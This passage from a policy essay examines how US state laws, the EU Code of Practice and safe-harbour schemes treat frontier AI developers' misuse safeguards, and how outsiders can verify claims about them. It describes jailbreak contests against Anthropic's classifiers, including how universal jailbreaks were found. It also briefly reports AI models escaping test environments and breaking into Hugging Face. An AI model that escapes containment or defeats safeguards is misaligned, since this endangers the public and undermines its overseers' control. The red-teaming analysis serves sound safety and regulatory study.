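- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the measures the developer applies when a model reaches them
- how it reviews whether those measures are adequate before release
- how it uses outsiders to test them

The statute sets no performance level for any of these, so a developer could describe its approach by writing "we use outside testers when our schedule allows."

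The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework, which makes a company policy legally binding. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to include an attack success rate. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the removals where it can and keep the full text for five years.

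SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3%. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing it.

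### Weak promises and broken promises

Suppose Companies A and B from the EU example both qualify as large developers in California. Both have safeguards that last about 100 hours against an expert, but A's framework requires 40 hours and B's requires 400. If both release their models, A has complied with SB 53 and B has broken it. If B announces that its model met every requirement in its framework, it has also made a false statement.

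The attorney general would need only B's framework and test results to prove the breach. No expert would have to testify about how long a good safeguard should last, because B's own framework sets that standard. The FTC's order against LabMD was unenforceable because it lacked a standard of this kind.

The attorney general would have no case against A under SB 53. Other laws might still apply, because SB 53 doesn't relieve developers of their duties under those laws. Someone could argue that 40 hours was negligent, but only after being injured in an attack.

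B's lawyers would probably advise it to replace 400 hours with 40, or with a vague phrase like "extensive testing". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over this or any other alleged breach of SB 53.

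A developer can also withdraw a promise. Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. If it had kept them in its framework, releasing a model that they required it to hold back would have broken the law, but after the change the same release could be lawful. SB 53 required only that Anthropic publish the new version and explain it.

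The timing doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the change. A company that pauses alone loses business to its rivals whatever California does, and a $1 million penalty is small by comparison. But a law that penalises only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and a developer that uses such a clause hasn't broken its promise.

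Publication discourages developers somewhat from weakening their frameworks, because customers, journalists and employees can see the change and compare the developer's reasons with what it used to say. However, they may not see the change until after a model is released. A developer could apparently weaken its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June, and publish the new framework on 1 July. It would still have to publish a transparency report at release, and could not lawfully mislead readers in that report about the requirements the model had met.

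### The duties that legislators dropped

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties and similar harms. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it would also have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court could have judged Company A's 40 hours much as it could have judged Wyndham's missing firewall. Where experts disagreed, the court would also have faced the same difficulty as in the LabMD case.

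Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted by Kiowa County Press, he complained that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He also objected that small models could be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow their advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that safety and liability provisions were lost after the technology industry lobbied against them. The enacted text states that "collective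 safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, but it does not require them to do so.

New York followed a similar course. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, including the removal of this ban, before signing the act that December.

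| Bill | Duty concerning the safeguards themselves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Lawmakers removed the ban |
| SB 53, California | Publish a framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
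| RAISE Act as enacted, New York | Publish a framework and follow it | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The ban on unreasonable risk would have been difficult to enforce in most cases, because New York would have had to show how much danger a model added and why that was too much, which involves the same uncertainties as a harm target. The ban would have been most useful in extreme cases, such as when a developer's own tests showed that its model could guide novices through making a weapon and that anyone could jailbreak it in ten minutes. Under the enacted laws, that developer could release the model if its framework allowed the release and the developer described the risk honestly.

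The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift in several states, where bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. Legislators avoided a dispute over what counts as reasonable care, but they also gave up the power to act against a developer that openly discloses its carelessness.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, but it requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

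New York also assigns oversight to its Department of Financial Services, whose cybersecurity rules require financial firms to use multi-factor authentication. The department has experience checking companies' security and can issue rules under the Act, so it could make the required disclosures more specific and easier to compare. California divides oversight between its emergency services office, which receives reports, and its attorney general, who brings cases in court.

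Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has the same main elements, published frameworks and incident reports. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, whereas New York's is a specialist agency. Neither state sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had jailbroken the models, so this was a failure of containment rather than of misuse safeguards. But the incident revealed a weakness in SB 53's reporting duty that also affects misuse.

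California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
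- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can therefore qualify only if the model deceived its developer. SB 53 still requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, so the attorney general could have examined whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

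The developer would also not have to report the March jailbreak to California if a stranger had obtained complete instructions for growing a pathogen but had not yet harmed anyone. The deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. The same jailbreak would be at least a possible near miss under the EU Code.

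Outsiders may learn little even from a reportable incident. The developer must report the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Without logs, a regulator may be unable to tell whether an attacker used a new jailbreak or one the developer had known about for months. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

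In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request was less of a sacrifice than it might seem.

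Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including some ideas from the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, but the only specific change it requests to incident reporting is a wider definition that covers loss of control. If legislators changed nothing else, a developer would have to report that a model escaped from a test, but not that a user extracted instructions for a weapon.

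The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout development and use, and would let it order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. The announcement doesn't specify what the baseline would require of a misuse safeguard, so the state would still have to decide this, which SB 53 left to developers.

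### Disclosure as a first step

Researchers who defend SB 53 mostly value it for the evidence it produces. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, so that later laws can rest on better information. Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and also want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

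Their description fits the "trust" half of SB 53 better than the "verify" half. The statute protects employees who report dangers or violations, and the attorney general can sue over false statements. But it doesn't give any official routine power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. If a developer commits to a 200-hour test in its framework and stops after 50 hours, the state will probably find out only if an employee reports it.

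*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also sees value in holding developers to their safety commitments. Like Coglianese and Crum's case for a leash, its argument is a stronger objection to prescribing a particular filter than to setting any minimum standard.

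Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that nobody checks whether the frameworks are good enough. Its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, distinguishes whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework meets a minimum standard. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks but does not require the frameworks to meet such a standard. ARI wants a federal regulator to assess both.

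Under ARI's plan, the regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and review them periodically. Public safety margins could never fall from one review to the next, so a developer could not weaken a commitment below the current minimum. The standards could go beyond common industry practice, and if one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the standards for all. That would give leading developers the same reason to hide their best defences as a state-of-the-art rule does. The plan covers companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training, so it would include the well-funded start-up that SB 53 does not cover.

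ARI's blueprint gives someone other than the developer the job of setting the minimum for a biology filter, which is the main thing missing from the state laws. The blueprint does not set that minimum itself.

### Federal review without published criteria

ARI also says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Its summary doesn't name the models, the officials or the legal power they used. Newsom's November announcement describes a federal government that leaves regulation to the companies, which is almost the opposite. ARI and Newsom are both arguing for new laws, and their descriptions support their own cases.

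The two accounts are partly compatible, because a government can oppose binding rules in general and still intervene in individual cases. The clearest public example is the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. They support ARI's complaint about criteria, since no published standard defined which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify them. But the government imposed the controls after the model's release, so they are not evidence that officials regularly block models beforehand. ARI's broader claim may be true, but there is little public evidence for it.

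Confidential review lets officials act within days, use intelligence about would-be attackers that they couldn't publish, and respond to dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. But a developer can't design its safeguards to meet criteria it has never seen, and it can't easily show that officials treated a rival with the same weakness more leniently. Outsiders can't tell whether a delay prevented an attack, resulted from a misunderstanding or favoured a competitor.

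With a published standard, the government would announce the test and the pass mark before a developer applied them. For example, it might require that testers with specified skills fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. Officials could still keep the individual attacks secret. If they blocked a model that had passed, they would have to explain what new danger justified the decision.

Under ARI's proposal, the government would keep a limited emergency power for such dangers. Senior officials named in the statute could halt a release or recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Had these rules applied to Fable 5, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June or let the model return. A judge could then have considered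 Anthropic's argument that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where this happens. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Moses reports that a Justice Department AI litigation task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

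President Trump ordered the creation of that task force in December 2025, but an executive order does not repeal a state statute. To block a state law, either the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or Congress would have to pass a preemption law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress has considered other proposals since, but SB 53 remains in force and New York is preparing to apply its Act in January.

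Developers now propose to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption of state law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and preempt the states. Developers would have one set of duties instead of three, and the public would still get the disclosures. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models.

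Under ARI's plan, a developer that met the federal standard would satisfy any state requirement that was equal or weaker, but states could still set stricter ones. That power matters for misuse safeguards because none of the three states has yet set a minimum level of protection. If Congress copied their laws and barred states from going further, California could not adopt the baseline standards it proposed in November, and Company A could keep its 40 hours until Congress acted again.

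## Legal protection for developers who follow a code

A safe harbour gives a company some legal protection if something goes wrong, provided the company has adopted a practice that the law names, such as a code or a technical standard. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would make a similar trade on a larger scale, exchanging one set of duties for relief from others. Wyndham complained that nobody had told it which security practices the law required. With a safe harbour, a company knows at least one set of practices that will help it in court. The government gets companies to adopt good practices without having to prove that each company was careless.

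### Conclusive protection, presumptions and evidence

Suppose a code requires developers to test their filters against published jailbreaks every six months. A developer runs the test in January, and its filter does well. In February, a researcher posts a new jailbreak for the developer's biology-capable model. The developer's staff read the post but do nothing. In March, someone uses the jailbreak to get instructions for growing a pathogen, and the regulator tries to fine the developer for inadequate safeguards.

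If following the code gives conclusive protection, the developer wins by proving that it ran the January test. The February post makes no difference, because the code didn't require a response to it.

If following the code creates a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the safeguards were adequate unless the regulator proves otherwise. In this case the regulator probably could, by showing that staff knew about the jailbreak and ignored it. But if nobody had known about the jailbreak before March, and two equally good experts disagreed about the filter, the developer would win.

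If following the code is only evidence, the court weighs the January test alongside the other evidence. The ignored post would again count heavily against the developer. If the experts disagreed, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove its safeguards were appropriate, as the Bulgarian tax agency had to do for its security, would lose.

A presumption therefore matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it often will be with AI safeguards. A legislature can also reduce the penalty without changing liability. Since 2021, Connecticut has protected companies that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework from punitive damages after a data breach, unless they were grossly negligent or worse. Victims can still claim ordinary compensation.

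### What the EU Code gives a signatory

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models "initially rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their documentation and copyright duties. Article 55(2) does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk, and it is these duties that cover misuse safeguards. Providers can use a code in this way only until a harmonised standard appears, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request.

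Using a code to demonstrate compliance gives a developer less protection than a presumption of conformity would. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and rules out such a presumption. If a signatory's chatbot is jailbroken, the company can therefore use its tests and reports under the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still find that the company did too little to reduce the risk.

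A harmonised standard would give the developer more protection. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard "shall be presumed" to meet the Act's requirements, once the standard's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission would then have to show that the safeguards were inadequate even though the developer had followed the standard. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses, so a standard on how to document red-teaming would not help a developer prove that its filter was robust. The European Commission's *Article 41* attaches the same presumption to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself. Neither kind of document exists yet for general-purpose models, and the standards for high-risk AI systems are late.

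*Article 56* sets out how a code acquires its effect. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, takes "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member states, and publishes its conclusion. Before the 2026 amendment, the Commission could also approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117* records. On one reading, that would have made the Code the only acceptable way to comply. The amendment removed this power. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but the new recital indicates that a positive assessment is enough, and the Code has one. (The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently by mistake.)

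Signatories may gain more from how the European Commission supervises them than from the Code's legal effect. The Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Until August 2026, it treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information.

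### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. At the start of August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had declined to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The list included no major Chinese developer.

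A company that hasn't signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the European Commission assesses. The Commission's instructions for submitting documents also provide for reports from non-signatories on how they intend to comply. ALLAI expects such companies to need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. The Code could still serve as the standard for companies that rejected it. If Meta released a biology-capable model, for example, it might have to explain why its own red-teaming was as demanding as the Code's.

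A developer can sign a code and still have weak safeguards. All four developers in FAR.AI's July 2026 test had signed the safety and security chapter, yet the models from xAI and Google failed the test. The Commission could not impose fines until the following month, so the weaker signatories may improve. For now, a regulator that relaxed its supervision of all signatories equally would relax it for some companies with weak filters.

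### American defences for following a framework

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives companies a complete defence when customers bring tort claims alleging that poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a company must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. The defence has a much stronger effect than the EU Code, although it doesn't cover contract claims or action by regulators.

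The Ohio defence depends mainly on having a suitable programme and following it. The programme must fit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data, but the law doesn't specify how well the programme must resist an attack. A court may still have to decide whether the company "reasonably" conformed, so experts could disagree as they did in LabMD, though over a narrower question.

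The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves or commit crimes. A developer has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through red-teaming. These defences give developers a reason to look for problems, unlike the duties in Coglianese and Lazer's model that discouraged looking.

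However, the Texas defence would rarely matter after a jailbreak, because a developer whose filter fails usually didn't intend the harm, and the Act separately protects developers when someone else uses their system in a prohibited way. NIST's profile also lists many suggested actions but sets no required level of robustness.

California's SB 53 gives developers stronger protection, but only for the much narrower duty of reporting incidents. The state's emergency services office may designate federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version. As long as it does, the state treats it as complying with the reporting duty, but if it fails to, it violates SB 53. This spares developers from reporting under two systems. They must still publish and follow a frontier AI framework,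 and the protection doesn't cover the quality of their safeguards.

### Private bodies that certify developers

A government may lack the staff to write a good code for AI safeguards or to keep it current. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private organisations to do this work. Developers could choose to join one, and it would check that they met a "heightened standard of care". In return, they would get protection from tort liability when customers misused their models.

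Ball says such a system should encourage developers, among other tasks, to make their models resist jailbreaks and to monitor for illicit requests. Each body would oversee a whole company instead of certifying individual models, partly because developers already update their models almost weekly. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, so governments could learn which approach worked best.

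Private certifiers might also compete by being lenient. New Zealand's private building certifiers depended on builders for business, and many of the homes they approved leaked. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent such a "race to the bottom". For misuse safeguards, the government would have to notice when a certifier accepted weak filters, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector.

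In 2025 California considered a similar bill, SB 813, from state senator Jerry McNerney. Under an early version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, favours a related idea, regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. In the version that Hadfield developed earlier with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government licenses private regulators and sets the outcomes they must achieve, and developers must buy services from one of them. This would make lenient regulators easier to detect. If the same testers needed 200 hours to jailbreak models under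 one private regulator and 5 hours under another, the government would have good reason to question the second one's licence. The government would still have to decide which outcome to require.

### Known jailbreaks and outdated codes

A safe harbour for misuse safeguards should stop protecting a developer that ignores a known jailbreak. Utah's 2021 law has a similar rule for data breaches. It offers a defence like Ohio's, but a company loses that defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach because of that threat. The developer that ignored the February post would probably lose its protection under such a rule. The code would also have to require regular testing, since otherwise a developer could keep its protection by not looking for jailbreaks.

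The EU Code has a similar effect. Signatories must act when a risk becomes unacceptable and review their frameworks early if their safeguards become materially less effective, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that ignores a serious public jailbreak no longer adheres to the Code and can't use it to demonstrate compliance. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for repairs, so the Commission and the developer could disagree about when the protection ended.

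In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council set a more demanding test for AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a system isn't meant for this, its provider breaks the new ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Parliament and Council explain in a recital that adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Providers should also fix reported ways of getting around the safeguards. A provider's legal position therefore depends on how well its safeguards work and whether it fixes their flaws. The same test would be harder to apply to biology, because almost anyone can recognise a prohibited image but only specialists can judge whether instructions for growing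 a pathogen would work.

Every scheme also depends on someone keeping the required practice up to date.

| Law or proposal | What the company follows | What it gets | Who updates the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The safety and security chapter | Evidence of compliance and lighter supervision | The AI Office, which reviews it at least every two years |
| EU harmonised standard | A published standard, once one exists | A presumption of compliance | European standards organisations |
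| Ohio | A recognised cybersecurity framework | A defence to tort claims after a data breach | The framework's publisher |
| Texas | NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework | A defence for violations found by internal review | NIST or the other framework's publisher |
| SB 53 | Designated federal reporting rules | Compliance with the state's reporting duty | The federal government |
| Ball's proposal | A private body's standards | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | The private body |

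Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes. That is reasonable for a cybersecurity programme, but an attacker could use a public jailbreak many times in a year. A code can avoid some of the delay by requiring developers to track new attacks and respond to them within days, instead of listing the attacks they must resist.

### The incentive to do more than the code requires

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an attack for which it would have to pay $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million a year. Following the code reduces the chance to 0.6%. Better account monitoring, which the code doesn't require, would reduce it to 0.3% for another $2 million a year.

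If following the code costs $3 million a year, the developer will follow it even without a safe harbour, because doing so saves $4 million in expected liability. It will also buy the monitoring, which saves another $3 million. But if the law conclusively protects anyone who follows the code, the monitoring saves the developer nothing, so the developer stops paying for it and the chance of an attack doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

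For a second developer, following the code costs $6 million. Without a safe harbour, this developer takes no precautions, since even the code and the monitoring together would cost $8 million and save only $7 million. With the safe harbour, it follows the code to escape the full $10 million, and the chance of an attack falls from 1% to 0.6%. The law therefore makes the second developer safer, although it makes the first more dangerous. A rebuttable presumption would preserve more of the first developer's incentive, because that developer could still lose in court if it was careless. Adding the monitoring to the code would also help, if whoever updates the code noticed that the monitoring worked.

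These incentives depend on developers expecting to be held liable for attacks. Victims would often struggle to prove that a model caused an attack. Developers who expect to win such cases anyway gain little from protection from liability, so few will accept outside oversight to get it. Ball's voluntary scheme would therefore attract more developers in a country where courts were willing to hold them liable for misuse.

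There is little evidence on whether such laws improve security. Nobody appears to have shown convincingly that Ohio's law changed what companies did, and companies that adopt a framework may have been more careful to begin with. The closest evidence concerns encryption, which many American states encouraged by exempting encrypted data from their breach notification laws. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals and reported in 2011 that those using encryption had no fewer publicised data losses, and had more losses from internal fraud and missing computer equipment. Encryption doesn't stop a dishonest employee, and hospitals that had it may have become less careful about other risks. A developer that earned legal protection by installing a particular filter might likewise pay less attention to the accounts trying to get past it.

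## Verifying developers' claims about their safeguards

A developer can't earn legal protection by following a code unless someone can tell whether it did. Suppose a developer makes three claims about its chatbot's biology safeguards. The first is that an expert would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. The second is that the company's own testers attacked the safeguards for 200 hours before release, as its framework requires. The third is that the remaining risk of a biological attack is acceptable.

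Outsiders often find the claims with the most serious consequences the hardest to reproduce, a pattern that Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion".

### Resisting attack for 100 hours

A checker can test the 100-hour claim by hiring experts to attack the chatbot. The experts need access to the system that customers use, because a copy in a test environment may have different filters. They also need the developer's questions, its scoring rules and an identifier for the version the developer tested. A version without safeguards also helps, because the experts can compare its answers with the ones they extract. Otherwise they might mistake a vague or wrong answer for a successful jailbreak.

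A developer's claim that testers spent 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak could be accurate and still mislead. The testers could be fifty people who each tried for two hours, which is too little time to learn much from the chatbot's refusals. The developer might have tested a strict filter setting and then sold a looser one. It might also count a jailbreak as universal only if it works on every question, which would exclude one that works on nine out of ten.

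### Following the testing process

The checker can use records to establish whether the 200 hours of testing took place. These would include dated transcripts of the attacks, the testers' timesheets, a list of the weaknesses they found and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Server logs are useful because a manager can't rewrite them as easily as a report. The checker should also interview the testers without their managers present.

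The EU Code helps auditors decide whom else to interview. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An auditor could ask the person responsible for assurance what they checked, then ask the testers whether that matches what happened.

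Complete records may still describe poor work. The testers could have spent 200 hours repeating attacks that the filter already blocked, or attacked a version that the company replaced before release. They could have reported a serious jailbreak that nobody fixed. As with the Nimrod's safety case, someone has to judge the quality of the work, and the checker may have to repeat some of the tests.

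Some process claims, such as "we test extensively", are too vague to check because no record could contradict them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors mostly take their own measurements and seldom confirm companies' claims, partly because few of the claims are specific enough.

### Keeping the risk acceptable

No single test can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The risk depends on the safeguards, the uplift, and the number of attackers. How much risk the public should bear is also a political question.

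A checker can still examine the argument. If the developer assumes two serious attackers a year, the checker can ask where that figure came from and whether the conclusion would hold with 20. The checker can also see whether the developer met the limit in its own framework. Checking this kind of claim requires more access than checking either of the others. The checker needs test results, the unprotected model, records of past misuse, and staff who can explain the assumptions.

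A developer's claim about its safeguards might be true of its chatbot but not of the company as a whole. Developers keep several versions of a model, including previews for partners and tools for their own staff, and an auditor may examine only the best-protected one. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". For example, a good audit result for Claude Fable 5.1 would be weak evidence about the risk from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the less protected form of the same model.

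### What Anthropic's jailbreak contests proved

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from two contests to defeat its classifiers. The first was a private bounty programme on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and nobody succeeded.

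If one expert had spent those 3,000 hours with a constant chance of success, the result would suggest that a search takes more than 1,000 hours on average. But the 183 participants averaged only about 16 hours each, and they mostly started from nothing. A team that worked together for months might have learned much more.

The prototype was also impractical to sell, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a more usable version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to attack a system of this kind from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons.

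Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The 4.4% figure therefore did not rule out a universal jailbreak, and a participant found one within a week of the figure's publication.

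HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two successful participants used several different jailbreaks. If only those two had succeeded, Anthropic could have truthfully said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though two people had obtained every answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had similarly objected to the bounty's goal because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

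The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again with some corrections. Even at this low error rate, a few errors could have changed the result, because only four people passed. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short.

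Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers. It reports in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the successor over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the old one. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the new system.

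In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that a well-resourced attacker could evade the classifiers deployed on three newer Claude models with little loss in answer quality. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models.

A failed campaign therefore shows only that certain people, with a certain amount of time and a certain definition of success, did not defeat the version they tested. That is useful evidence if the people were skilled and that version is the one on sale. A developer that reports only the total hours leaves out the testers' skill, their definition of success and the version they tested, all of which a regulator needs to know.

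### Safeguards that change after the test

Customers may be using a different system from the one tested by the time a regulator reads the test report. A developer can alter the filters, the threshold for blocking an answer, the tools the model can use, or the rules for choosing which model answers a question. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Outside evaluators have seen companies update a model during a test, and switch to a weaker one without notice when their servers were busy. In its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic warns that the classifiers might change in response to feedback.

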